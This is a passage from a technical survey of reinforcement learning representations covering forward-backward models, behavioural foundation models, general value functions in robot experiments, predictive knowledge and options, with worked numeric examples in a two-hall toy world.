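M is the successor measure of the policy with task vector z, and ρ is the frequency of state s⁺ in the training data. Touati and Ollivier describe F, the forward part, as representing a state's future, and B, the backward part, as representing the ways to reach a state. If F · B is large for two states, the second is reachable from the first.

To find Q for a reward r, we multiply the visits by the rewards and sum over s⁺. F doesn't depend on s⁺, so it moves outside the sum:

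Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · E[ r(s⁺) · B(s⁺) ]

The average is over states in the training data. It is a list of numbers that depends only on the reward, and the method uses this list as the task vector:

```
z ← average of r(s) · B(s) over sampled states
in each state s:
    take the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z
```

F(s, a, z) · z is the value of policy z under the new reward, and policy z always takes the action with the highest value. A policy that no single-step change can improve is optimal, so if the factorization is exact, the agent behaves optimally for every possible reward. Setting z to B of a particular state sends the agent to that state.

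The two-hall world is small enough to factorize exactly. The original version of the method counts state-action pairs, which here are the four moves A-left, A-right, B-left and B-right. Assume each makes up a quarter of the data. For each move, B has four entries, with a 2 in that move's position and zeros elsewhere. F is then twice the discounted count of each move. When every item is worth 1, the rewards r for the four moves are (2, 1, 1, 3), and averaging r · B over the data gives z = (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5). The best plan is left and then right, for which F is (2, 0, 0, 1). The dot product of F and z is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1.5 = 3.5, as before.

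This example saves no memory, because it uses four numbers for four moves. In a continuous world, an exact factorization would need infinitely long lists. Touati and colleagues point out that with a list of length d, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the d entries of B. FB therefore has the same kind of limit as successor features. F is a set of successor features for a rescaled version of B. The difference is that FB also learns the features, by finding those that best reproduce the visits.

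### The training loss, term by term

The successor measure obeys a Bellman equation. Future visits to a state consist of a possible visit at the next step and the discounted visits after that. The 2023 version of the method, in which B takes only a state, turns this into the loss

E[ ( F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) − γ · F̄(s′, a′, z) · B̄(s⁺) )² ] − 2 · E[ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ]

Here s, a and s′ come from a recorded step, a′ is the action policy z takes in s′, and s⁺ is an unrelated state drawn from the data. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks that stay fixed during each update.

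The squared term makes the predicted visits to s⁺ consistent from one step to the next. On its own, it would be minimized if F and B were zero everywhere. The last term prevents this by raising F · B for the state the agent reached. Because this term is subtracted, a network that links states to their real successors can push the loss below zero, so the all-zero solution is no longer the best one.

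The last term also removes the need to check whether the random state s⁺ equals the next state s′. A direct version of the Bellman equation would require this check, but the two states almost never match in a continuous world. Expanding the square replaces the check with an average over recorded next states, which are available at every step in the data.

Two further loss terms help in practice. One keeps the entries of B uncorrelated and similar in size, because otherwise training could double F and halve B without changing their product. The other focuses training on the accuracy of F · z, the only combination that affects the agent's actions. For continuous actions, such as joint torques, a separate network learns to pick the best action.

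The training is circular because F both predicts what policy z will do and determines policy z. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) ask whether FB delivers optimal control for arbitrary rewards, and call its objective and learning behaviour mysterious. Their simpler version, one-step FB, trains F and B only for the policy that collected the data, then derives task-specific policies from them. This removes the circularity but loses the guarantee of optimality, because improving the data-collecting policy once doesn't generally produce the best policy.

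### Eleven methods on thirteen tasks

Touati and Ollivier first tested FB on mazes, the video game Ms. Pac-Man and a simulated robot arm. The 2023 study compared FB with successor features built on ten kinds of features. The 13 tasks involved reaching goals in a maze and controlling a simulated two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. The models learned from recordings made by exploration programs, and the study ran each combination of method, task and recording with ten random seeds. Most models used 50 features, and those for the maze used 100.

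The table lists where each method performed well, apart from the four-legged robot, on which many methods did, including random features.

| Source of the features | Maze | Walker | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB, learned together with the predictions | yes | yes | yes |
| Laplacian: patterns that change slowly along recorded paths | yes | yes | yes |
| Compressed table of single steps | yes | | |
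| Compressed table of long-run visits by the exploration program | | yes | yes |
| Predicting the next state | | yes | yes |
| Predicting which action links two states | | yes | yes |
| Predicting the features of the next state | | | |
| Redrawing the state | | | |
| Contrasting nearby states with distant ones | | | |
| Seeking diverse behaviour | | | |
| A random network | | | |

The baseline was TD3, a standard algorithm trained separately on each task using the same recordings with rewards added. FB reached 81% of TD3's performance on average, and 85% on the best set of recordings. Laplacian features came second with 74%.

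The researchers suggest why compressing long-run visits works better than compressing single steps. A moving body barely changes position in one step, so a table of single steps contains mostly fine detail, which a short list of numbers represents poorly. Over longer periods the detail blurs, and a few broad patterns account for much of what remains.

The results show that one model can serve many rewards with a moderate loss in performance, but only on a small scale. All the environments were deterministic. Outside the maze, the model also needed 10,000 states labelled with rewards to identify each task, so "zero-shot" means only that it did no further training.

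### Behavioural foundation models

Researchers now call these models behavioural foundation models, by analogy with large pretrained language models. In 2025, Tirinzoni and colleagues extended FB to humanoid control. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues explain that recent humanoid models add a second value function during training, which favours movements like those in expert motion-capture recordings. Training therefore uses no task rewards but still builds in preferences, since the recordings influence how the body moves whatever the later task. In their tests, a simulated G1 humanoid followed movements from 4.6 hours of recorded motion, though less accurately when one model had to cope with varying wind and gravity.

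*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* searches the space of task vectors for many good behaviours instead of one. Random vectors produced varied and competent behaviour, and vectors between two good ones usually produced meaningful mixtures of their behaviours. Across 18 tasks, searching task vectors worked better than searching network weights, most clearly where rewards were rare.

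### Rewards the features cannot express

When the features can't express a reward exactly, the usual procedure fits it by least squares and follows the policy for the fitted reward. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that this can select a poor policy even when the model contains a better one. Least squares minimises the average error, so the fit depends mostly on common states, and the best states may be rare.

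Suppose the only feature is the number of parcels, and the data contain 100 steps that each bring one parcel and earn −0.1, and one step that brings three parcels and earns 1. The best-fitting weight is −7/109, or about −0.064 per parcel. The predicted reward for the three-parcel step is then about −0.19, lower than for the one-parcel steps, so the agent avoids the step it should prefer. Any positive weight would rank the steps correctly, even though it would fit the data worse.

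Tu and colleagues prove that the loss from following the fitted reward is at most

‖ΔM‖ · ‖Δr‖

where Δr is the error in the reward and ΔM is the difference between the visits of the chosen policy and those of the best one. A wrong reward does no harm if it leads to the right visits. Their method, BLS, therefore starts from the least-squares solution and adjusts z to minimise

log Σ exp(−φ · z) + log Σ exp(φ · z) + λ · E[ ( φ · z − φ · z₀ )² ]

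The left-hand sum covers states with rewards above a threshold, and the other covers states with rewards below it. Minimising these sums raises the lowest fitted rewards among the high-reward states and lowers the highest among the low-reward states. In the parcel example, they equal a constant minus twice the price, so minimising them pushes the price up. The last term keeps the fitted rewards close to those of the least-squares solution z₀, and λ sets its strength.

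BLS improved performance on 18 of 20 tasks in a standard set of simulated bodies and on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks, all with frequent rewards. On a set of goal-reaching tasks, it raised the average success rate for all five kinds of features tested, but not the rate on every task. With FB features, a simulated ant's success rate rose from 77.5% to 88.8% in one maze but fell from 51.5% to 45.7% in another. The best λ depends on whether rewards are frequent or rare, so a user has to know something about the reward to choose it.

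The method relies on the observation that rewards with the same ranking usually lead to similar behaviour, though Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this is not guaranteed. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 that is offered 1 now or 3 one step later should wait, because the later reward is worth 1.5. If the later reward is 1.5 instead, it is worth only 0.75, so the agent should take the 1 now, even though the two rewards are still ranked the same way.

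Other methods also correct the task vector z. Tu and colleagues describe ReLA, which trains a small extra value function for the part of the reward that the features miss, and LoLA, which tries different task vectors in the environment and compares the results. Both need new experience on the task. ZOL works from existing data and uses FB's visit predictions to correct for differences between the recorded behaviour and the policy being considered. All of these methods change only the task vector, not the policy network, so they can't produce behaviour the model never learned.

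### Which tasks to sample in training

A better task vector doesn't help if the model was trained mostly on useless tasks. Many methods draw the task vector z for training at random from all directions in feature space. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows that this gives a weak training signal when there are many features, because an agent's possible behaviours differ in only a few directions.

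The signal is measured as the variance of the return across policies. For random task vectors of length 1, its average is the sum of the variances of the policies' discounted feature totals, divided by the number of features d. Suppose policies differ only in coffees and parcels, with a variance of 1 in each. If those are the only features, the average signal is 2/2, or 1. Adding 48 features on which all policies score the same lowers it to 2/50, or 0.04. A task vector of length 1 that rewards only coffee would still give a signal of 1.

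The decline towards zero is partly due to choosing vectors of length 1. Many models use vectors of length √d, which would cancel the decline. But rescaling every vector doesn't change how directions compare, so the coffee vector still gives 25 times the signal of an average one.

Bendib and colleagues instead compute each task vector from a stretch of recorded behaviour, by adding up its discounted features and scaling the result to length 1. In the two-hall world, a run that goes left and then right has totals of (2, 1.5), which scale to z = (0.8, 0.6). Going left and then right is the best plan for this z, but in general the recorded behaviour need not be optimal for its own task vector. Using these vectors in place of random ones improved performance by 20% on average across several environments and methods.

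The gain depends on later tasks resembling the recordings. Bendib and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since benchmark tasks such as walking and jumping usually call for movements that the data contain. Relying on recordings also narrows the set of rewards the model is trained for. If the features are simple counts, such as coffees and parcels, no recording can produce a negative weight, so the model would never be trained to avoid an item. This is less of a problem with learned features, which can take negative values.

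### Finding the task by acting

All of these methods require someone to label many states with rewards before the agent acts. This isn't possible when the reward comes from a user's reactions or a changing electricity price. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) have the agent find the task vector by trial and error, using behaviours from the pretrained model.

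At each step, their method, USF-UCB, chooses the z that maximises

ψ(s, z) · ẑ + √β · √( ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z) )

where ẑ is the current estimate of the reward weights. V starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix and grows with each feature the agent encounters, so the last term is large for policies that would visit unfamiliar features. β controls how much this counts.

Suppose V starts as the identity, β is 1, and each coffee or parcel gives a reward of 1. An agent in the two-hall world has made one "always left" trip and seen two coffees and then one, so V's entry for coffee is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, while the entry for parcels is still 1. The agent's estimated rewards are 5/6 per coffee and 0 per parcel. "Always left" scores 2.08 for expected reward and 1.02 for exploration, a total of 3.10. "Always right" scores 0 and 2.5, a total of 2.5. Going left and then right scores 1.67 and 1.71,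 a total of 3.38, so the agent chooses it. On that trip, it collects coffee, which it already knows is valuable, and learns about parcels.

Bagot and colleagues tested the method on a 9 × 9 grid as a proof of concept. Optimising the vector z by gradient descent was unstable, so they chose from randomly sampled vectors instead. They have not yet derived a complete limit on the reward lost to exploring. Grigsby and colleagues used a related method, OpTI-BFM, on another 9 × 9 grid, where performance had only just levelled off by the end of six episodes. Agents that had trained with rewards adapted faster when the new task resembled their training tasks.

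### Switching between behaviours

One pair of networks, F and B, has to predict both what happens next and what happens hundreds of steps later. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (Stojanovic and Proutiere, 2026) suggests that these predictions are more reliable over short distances, and breaks long tasks into shorter ones. A high-level policy picks a nearby subgoal, and a low-level policy acts to reach it.

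To choose a subgoal w, the agent needs the value of heading for w and then switching to its main policy. Stojanovic and Proutiere prove that it can calculate this from predictions it already has:

V(s, heading for w) + g · [ V(w, main policy) − V(w, heading for w) ]

The factor g is the average discount on arrival at w. It equals the predicted visits to w from s divided by the predicted visits to w from w, both under the policy that heads for w. Suppose w is three steps from s, the discount is 0.9, the policy heading for w earns no reward, and the main policy is worth 10 from w. Then g is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the plan is worth 7.29. If the main policy is worth 6 from s, the plan gains 1.29.

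An optimal main policy could never gain from a detour, so the method compensates for flaws in the model's learned policies. The algorithm, FBπ-Switch, learns the visit predictions, then the high-level policy, then the low-level one. It outperformed versions without subgoals, both on reaching goals and on more general rewards, and matched the best hierarchical methods on reaching goals. Unlike many of those methods, it doesn't require a designer to set how many steps away a subgoal should be.

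### Features without names

The more reusable representations are also harder to interpret. In FB, this is partly because rotating F, B and the task vectors together leaves every prediction and policy unchanged. The training loss doesn't favour any particular rotation, so the seventh entry of these vectors may represent entirely different things in two equally good models from separate training runs. Labels written for one model's entries may therefore not fit another's.

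The product F · B avoids this problem because it estimates how much a policy will visit a particular state, relative to how common that state is in the data, and a person can choose a state they recognise. A person can also estimate a named quantity by treating it as a reward. In the two-hall example, multiplying each move's coffees by its B and averaging the results gives (1, 0, 0.5, 0). Multiplying this by F for the best plan, (2, 0, 0, 1), gives 2 coffees, and the same calculation for parcels gives 1.5. These are the successor features that a designer would have chosen, although the model was trained without named quantities. For a larger model, the accuracy of the answer is limited by the quality of the factorization and by how well the features can express the quantity.

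Some training choices make such answers less reliable. Touati and colleagues found that successor features performed better when training corrected only ψ · z, the value of each policy on its own task, rather than every entry of ψ. As with Simple SFs, errors in individual entries can then remain if they cancel out under the reward weights used in training, so the model can give a wrong answer about coffee alone. FB is more reliable for such questions because it keeps the full loss, which it needs to learn F and B together.

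Designers can also keep part of the model readable from the start. Touati and Ollivier gave B only the agent's position while F saw the full image, so the model could represent any reward that depended only on position, and a person knew what its predictions were about. Bagot and colleagues compared Laplacian features with features that each mark one region of their grid. With region features, each prediction is the discounted time the agent spends in a region, but the features can only represent rewards that are the same throughout each region. They also coloured the grid by the reward φ · z to show where a task vector sends the agent. A humanoid's state has too many dimensions for such a map, so the most practical way to find out what a task vector means may be to run the policy in a simulator and watch.

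## Posing and answering predictive questions with general value functions

With general value functions, a designer first specifies what the agent should predict, such as the number of parcels it would collect under a particular policy, and the agent then learns that number from experience. Each prediction therefore has a definition that a person can look up. In contrast, a person can ask a forward-backward model about coffee only after training, and the quality of the answer is limited by the features the model learned.

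### The parts of a question

A question consists of a cumulant (the signal to add up), a policy and a time scale, usually given as a discount. The two-hall world has a correct answer to each of these, starting in hall A:

| Question | Cumulant | Policy | Discount | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many parcels, if those from hall B count half? | parcels | always right | 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 |
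| How many parcels in all? | parcels | always right | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| How many parcels, if I only go left? | parcels | always left | any | 0 |
| How many steps until the run ends? | 1 per step | any | 1 | 2 |

The formula is that of an ordinary value function, with the cumulant c in place of the reward:

q(s, a) = E[ c₁ + γ c₂ + γ² c₃ + … ]

The agent can therefore learn the answer with the usual temporal-difference update. With a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, an agent that always goes right stores 1 parcel for hall A after its first run and 4 after its second. The first answer was wrong, but it was already an answer about parcels, and anyone could have found the mistake by sending the agent right twice and counting them. Sutton and colleagues base their idea of truth on such checks, and consider a stored prediction accurate to the extent that it matches the value its question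 defines.

How well the agent answers a question depends on the question and on the learner's features, experience and settings, so two learners with the same question can give different answers.

Sutton and colleagues also let the discount vary from state to state. A discount of 0.5 gives the same expected total as tossing a coin after each step and stopping the count on tails. In general, the count stops with probability 1 − γ(s) on arrival in state s, but the agent carries on. For one question about a race, the count might stop at the halfway point. For a question the racer's spouse might ask, it might stop when the racer comes home for dinner. A question can also add a terminal value when the count stops. If the cumulant is 0 throughout a game and the terminal value is 1 for a win, the answer is the probability of winning.

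Successor features are a set of general value functions that share one policy and one discount, such as the coffee and parcel questions for "always left". Other general value functions need not share a policy or discount, but then the agent can no longer multiply their answers by prices and add the results to get a value. At prices of (1, 1), adding the 2.5 coffees of "always left" to the 2.5 parcels of "always right" gives 5, although no policy in the two-hall world earns more than 3.5.

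### Learning many answers from one stream of experience

Horde, a 2011 robot architecture, consists of many small learners called demons, one for each question. They all receive the same sensor readings and actions. A prediction demon's question specifies a fixed policy, such as "drive forward", while a control demon learns the policy that maximises its cumulant. Demons can also build on each other. For example, one might learn to follow a wall, and another might predict whether the light sensor will read high at the end of that wall.

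A robot can follow only one policy at a time, even when its demons learn about many. Suppose the agent in the two-hall world goes left in hall A and then right in hall B. A learner that needs complete runs of the policy it is evaluating can't use this run for either "always left" or "always right". Off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy while following another, uses the first step for "always left" and the second for "always right". The difference is much larger on a robot. If it picks one of five actions at random each time, the chance that ten successive choices all match a given fixed policy is about one in ten million.

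Ordinary temporal-difference learning can become unstable in this setting when the learner uses features instead of a table. Horde therefore uses a variant that keeps a second set of weights for each question to correct the updates. The computation per step grows linearly with the number of features, so the robot can keep learning as it moves.

Sutton and colleagues tested general value functions on the Critterbot, a three-wheeled robot built to withstand hours of driving into walls. One demon predicted how many 30-millisecond time steps remained before the robot reached an obstacle. Another predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning, and adjusted its prediction when the researchers lifted the robot off carpet and then placed it on a wooden floor.

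In a third test, eight control demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading while the robot spun at random. After 100,000 steps, all eight performed near their best. A single demon that followed its own policy while learning needed about 25,000 steps to reach a comparable one, so learning eight in turn would have taken about 200,000. The saving was only twofold, but it would grow with the number of demons, because they can all learn from the same random spinning. In the last test, a demon used 8.5 hours of random wandering to learn to seek light. When placed facing away from a lamp, the robot typically turned at once and drove to it.

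### Thousands of predictions in a tenth of a second

These tests used few demons at a time, and the researchers chose features and settings separately for each. In *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, Modayil, White and Sutton (2011) asked how many predictions the Critterbot could learn at once with a single set of features. "Nexting" is a psychologist's word for the small predictions people constantly make, such as which note comes next in a tune.

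The robot followed the walls of a two-metre pen with a lamp on one side and completed a lap about every 40 seconds. It learned to predict all 53 of its sensor readings and 487 randomly chosen features, each on four time scales, for a total of 2,160 predictions. A discount γ corresponds to a time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the largest discount, 0.9875, gives a time scale of about 8 seconds.

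The learned 8-second prediction for a light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before it left. Most of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 30 minutes. By the end of the 3-hour-20-minute run, the prediction's error was close to that of the best possible weights, which the researchers calculated afterwards from the whole recording. Even those weights left some error, which only better features could have removed.

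All 2,160 predictions were about wall-following. White, Modayil and Sutton (2018), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, extended the method to several policies at once.

| Experiment | Predictions | Policies | Longest time scale | Computing time per 0.1-second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-following | 2,160 | 1 | 8 seconds | 55 milliseconds |
| Five constant actions | 795 | 5 | 0.5 seconds | 45 milliseconds |
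| Random policies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 seconds | 85 milliseconds |

In the experiment with five constant actions, the robot moved at random for 7.3 hours, regularly stopping to follow one of the five policies for five seconds so that the researchers could compare predictions with outcomes. They divided each squared error by the variance of the outcomes, so a learner that always guessed the average outcome would score 1. The average over all 795 questions ended below 1.0, which White and colleagues take to mean that the predictions explained a substantial part of the variation. A score below 1 only requires doing better than guessing the average outcome, but the researchers also scored every question whose outcome never varied as 1, which raised the average. None of the learners diverged, though some had in earlier runs with more aggressive settings.

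The tests took up half of the robot's time and would have been impractical with 1,000 policies. Checking a 2-second prediction takes more than 30 seconds, so checking each policy once would take over eight hours. White and colleagues instead estimated an internal error, the mean squared projected Bellman error, which is the part of the error in the Bellman equation that the learner could still correct with its features. On 265 questions, the curve for this measure looked much like the curve for the tested error, even after the researchers erased the learned weights halfway through.

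The internal error measures how far a learner is from its own best answer, which may be bad. Suppose a learner in the two-hall world has a single feature that is always on, so it must give the same answer in both halls. For discounted coffees under "always left", it settles on 2. The temporal-difference error is 2 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 1 in hall A and 1 − 2 = −1 in hall B, so the updates cancel out. The internal error is zero, although the correct answers are 2.5 and 1. White and colleagues acknowledge this difference between the two measures. For the 1,000 random policies, they report only the internal error, which shows that the robot was learning but not how accurate its predictions were.

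### From touch to rooms

The predictions in the robot experiments were about raw sensor readings and simple features of them. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (Ring, 2021) uses a thought experiment to address whether the same mechanism could produce knowledge of walls, rooms and doorways. It imagines a robot with a camera and a finger with a touch sensor at its tip. The robot can roll forwards or backwards, turn 30° left or right, and extend the finger. At first it doesn't know which of its inputs come from the camera or what its actions do.

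Ring calls general value functions "forecasts" and uses them as inputs for estimating other forecasts, as cumulants or terminal values of new forecasts, and as quantities that new behaviours learn to maximise. All his forecasts ultimately concern the touch sensor.

| Layer | What the robot predicts or computes | Everyday label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The touch reading if it extends its finger | Something in front |
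| 2–3 | The layer 1 prediction after turning, for each of 12 directions | Map of things to touch |
| 4 | The layer 1 prediction after turning until it is high | Something within reach |
| 5–6 | Forward steps until the layer 4 prediction is high, in each direction | Distance to obstacles |
| 7 | Steps it can roll with an obstacle staying close to one side | Wall |
| 8–9 | Steps to such a place, including a map by direction | Distance to walls |
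| 10 | Whether walls are near on four sides | Room |
| 11 | Whether obstacles are close on both sides and a room is just ahead | Doorway |

A twelfth layer, which Ring only sketches, would distinguish kitchens from living rooms by how the robot can get from one to the other.

In the second layer, the cumulant is zero and the terminal value is the robot's own layer 1 prediction. To learn whether there is something on its left, the robot therefore turns left and checks its new prediction about touching, without having to extend its finger each time. The maps also serve as a memory. If someone removes an obstacle behind the robot, the map still includes it as the robot turns, until the camera points at the empty space and the predictions change.

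Ring draws a much broader conclusion from such examples. His predictive knowledge hypothesis is that everything an agent knows is private to it and reducible to predictions about its own senses and actions. On this view, "My keys are in my pocket" means that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel keys. Ring calls the hypothesis a very strong claim and concedes that nobody knows whether predictions can capture everything an agent needs.

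The thought experiment supports only the claim that these definitions can express facts about walls and rooms. Ring chose every forecast by hand. He also assumed a perfect learning system, unlimited experience, and accurate predictions in each layer before the next one starts. A real robot's errors in predicting touch would carry over into its estimates of distance, and then into its predictions about walls and rooms.

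### When an accurate prediction is useless

Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, object that researchers call predictions knowledge without saying what a prediction must do to qualify. They start from a traditional philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Accuracy can stand in for truth, but they argue that reliability, a record of accurate predictions, isn't enough for justification.

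The argument adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A man drives through a district full of fake barn fronts, happens to look at the only real barn, and believes that he sees a barn. He is right, but only by luck. Whether his eyesight counts as reliable depends on whether we judge it in this district or in the whole country. Similarly, a learner that outputs random numbers will sometimes be exactly right. To rule out luck, we have to test the learner in many states, but a robot can't visit all of them, and nothing in the world determines which ones should count.

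Kearney and Pilarski also give an example from a robot arm controlled by a person. Two learners predicted the same quantity, the elbow angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds, but used different features. One learner's output rose before the elbow angle did. The other's only followed the angle but had lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

For example, suppose a contact sensor switches between 0 and 1 every 100 steps, and a learner must predict its next reading. A learner that repeats the current reading is wrong once in 100 steps, so its mean squared error is 0.01. A learner that anticipates every switch but is always off by 0.2 has a mean squared error of 0.04. The first learner's error is a quarter of the second's, but a robot that relied on the first would find out about each collision only when it happened.

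In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) show how the problem spreads to other predictions. They built the first two of Ring's layers in the video game Minecraft, where an agent moved around a square pen. One learner predicted touch from 100 randomly chosen pixels of the agent's view. Another had a single feature that was always on, so its prediction could only reflect how often the agent had recently been touching a wall. The single-feature learner had the lower internal error, by the same kind of measure White and colleagues used.

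The researchers then used each touch prediction as the cumulant for new "touch left" and "touch right" predictions. These second-layer learners all had good features and differed only in their cumulants. When the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, the wall was on its right, but the version built on the single-feature learner wrongly predicted a wall on the left as well. The second layer's internal errors differed only slightly between versions, so they were little help in detecting this mistake.

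Sutton and colleagues measure accuracy over a distribution of states and actions, and leave the choice of distribution open. One could therefore reply that the robot arm example shows a badly chosen test. If only the step before each switch of the contact sensor counts, the learner that repeats the current reading has an error of 1 and the other still has 0.04. But someone has to know in advance which moments matter, and a system that sets its own questions has no designer to tell it, so the barn argument still holds.

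The Minecraft result is weaker evidence against accuracy. A learner with one feature has almost nothing left to correct, so its internal error is a poor measure of how accurate its answers are, as in the two-hall example. Comparing its predictions with actual outcomes can reveal that they are poor. Modayil and colleagues made this comparison for the light sensor, and the single-feature version did far worse than the one with 6,065 features. This objection doesn't apply to the robot arm result, because Kearney and Pilarski did use actual outcomes.

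Kearney and colleagues propose examining the learner's weights and learning rates instead. Their method gives each feature its own learning rate, which shrinks once the feature's weight no longer needs much correction. They then divide the size of each weight by its learning rate. A high ratio indicates that the feature matters to the prediction and that its weight has become stable. The ratio separated the two touch predictions as well as the good and bad second-layer predictions, while the learning rates alone separated only the second-layer pair.

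The researchers tested this in one simple room, with a learner they had deliberately deprived of information. The ratio also measures whether the features suit the question, and they may suit it very well even if the question isn't worth asking. For example, a robot could predict a motor's temperature accurately without ever needing to know it.

Labels can also mislead readers about what a forecast means. Ring warns that a forecast called "steps to wall" counts the robot's future actions rather than measuring distance, so it would rise on a slippery floor even if the wall stayed where it was. His layer 4 forecast, "something within reach", is a clearer case. The behaviour in its question has a 10% chance of stopping at each step before the robot faces an obstacle. If a wall is directly behind the robot, six turns away, the correct answer is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A reader who goes by the label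 would think the robot was unsure whether the wall was there, but the robot may be quite certain of it, because the 0.53 reflects only the chance of stopping early.

Someone inspecting an agent therefore learns more from the exact question than from its name, but also needs to know in which situations the answers have been checked. The single-feature learner in Minecraft was trained on the right question about touch, yet its answer still amounted to a record of recent contact.

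### Choosing the questions

In the robot experiments, the designers mostly formed questions by combining every sensor with every time scale and, later, with several policies. This is easy to automate but soon produces too many questions. The Minecraft agent's view has 153,600 pixels (320 × 480). One question per pixel for each of five policies and three time scales would come to 2.3 million questions, and most neighbouring pixels would have nearly the same answers. Modayil and colleagues dealt with their large set of features by choosing 487 of them at random.

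Ring's layers may be a more selective source of questions, because new questions can refer to predictions and behaviours the agent has already learned. But his robot ends up with 47 forecasts and 18 behaviours, so asking what each forecast will be after each behaviour already gives 846 candidates for the next layer. Ring leaves open how an agent should decide which of these are interesting.

Kearney and colleagues note that researchers often judge what an agent has learned by the reward it earns on its main task. An agent could likewise keep only the questions whose answers help it earn more of that reward. It would then drop the question about motor temperature if no reward depended on it, but it would also favour knowledge that suits the current reward. In a two-hall world where only coffee earns reward, the agent would drop the parcel question and have no answer ready when parcels began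 to earn reward. A designer who wants the knowledge to stay useful after the reward changes has to protect some questions that don't yet help the agent earn reward.

Practical systems have relied on people to choose the predictions and decide how the controller uses them. Kearney and Pilarski cite bionic limbs and industrial laser welding, where engineers did both, and they describe choosing predictive questions without a designer as a largely unsolved problem.

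Even when people have chosen the questions, each learner needs a suitable learning rate, and tuning thousands of them by hand is impractical. Günther, Ady and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta*, using the Modular Prosthetic Limb, a robotic arm for people with amputations. The arm has 26 joints and delivers 108 sensor readings, including the load, position and temperature of its motors and the pressure on its fingertips. The recording lasted 30 minutes, with the arm alternating between rest and movement.

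Their method adjusts a separate learning rate for each feature. It raises the rate when successive corrections to a weight point in the same direction, because one larger correction would have been more efficient. Features irrelevant to the prediction end up with low rates. The self-tuning learners predicted about as well as ordinary ones whose learning rate the researchers had carefully set by hand. The learning rates also let the system detect patterns typical of failing sensors, such as those that freeze or produce only noise. This matters for a prosthetic arm worn every day, because a prediction that was accurate last month may depend on a sensor that has since stopped working.

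## Storing behaviours as options

A general value function only makes predictions, such as how many parcels an agent would collect by always going right, whereas an option gives the agent a behaviour to carry out. If the agent also knows where each option leads, it can plan with whole behaviours, such as fetching coffee, almost as if they were single actions. The definition of an option has changed little since 1999, but researchers still haven't settled which behaviours an agent should store.

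### An option and its model

Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, define an option by three parts:

- a start condition, which is the set of states where the agent may begin the option
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs
- a stop condition β(s), which is the probability that the option ends in state s

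The agent follows the option's policy until the option stops, and only then makes its next choice. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

In the two-hall world, the option "left, then right" may start in hall A, goes left there and right in hall B, and stops at the end. These parts are enough to carry out the behaviour, but they don't include its results. For planning, the agent also needs a model of the option, which predicts what it will gather and where it will be when the option stops. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the two parts of the model as

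r(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹ r_K ]

p(s′ | s, o) = Σ γᵏ · Pr( option o stops after k steps in state s′ )

where K is the number of steps until the option stops, and the sum runs over all possible k. The entries of p add up to less than 1 because each includes the discount for the time the option takes.

If the reward is likely to change, the model can replace r with discounted features, which are successor features summed only until the option stops. For "left, then right", the agent can calculate them from the models of the two moves. Going left in hall A gives features of (2, 0) and leads to hall B with a discount of 0.5. Going right in hall B gives features of (0, 3) and leads to the end, also with a discount of 0.5. Together, the two moves give (2, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 3) = (2, 1.5) and reach the end with a discount of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

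We can then calculate the option's value directly for any prices. At prices of (1, 1), for example, it is 3.5. The 0.25 has no effect here because nothing follows the option. If the last step led to a third hall where the agent could earn 4, the total would be 3.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.5.

An agent can also learn the model from experience, because both parts are general value functions. The cumulant for the first part is the reward or a feature. For the second, the cumulant is zero and the terminal value is 1 if the option stops in s′. (Sutton and colleagues' update for the second part omits the last step's discount, which their definition includes.) With off-policy learning, the agent can learn the model without running the whole option.

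### Planning in large steps

A planner can treat options and ordinary actions alike. Value iteration becomes

V(s) ← max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) · V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the states in which the option may stop. If the reward in the last of fifty halls changes, an option for walking there lets a single update carry the change back to the first hall.

Options also avoid a weakness of generalized policy improvement (GPI), which values each action as if the agent will follow one stored policy from then on. A planner that uses options assumes the agent will choose again whenever an option stops. The commuter who wants both coffee and food can therefore chain "go to the first café", "go to the second café" and "go to the office", even if no stored route connects all three places.

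The planner must evaluate each extra option in every state where the option may start, so an option that rarely belongs in a good plan can slow planning down. Sutton and colleagues demonstrate this in a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. A grey area lies between the start and the doorway, and each step there gives a reward of -1. With a discount of 0.99, the best route goes round the grey area and has a value of about 0.84.

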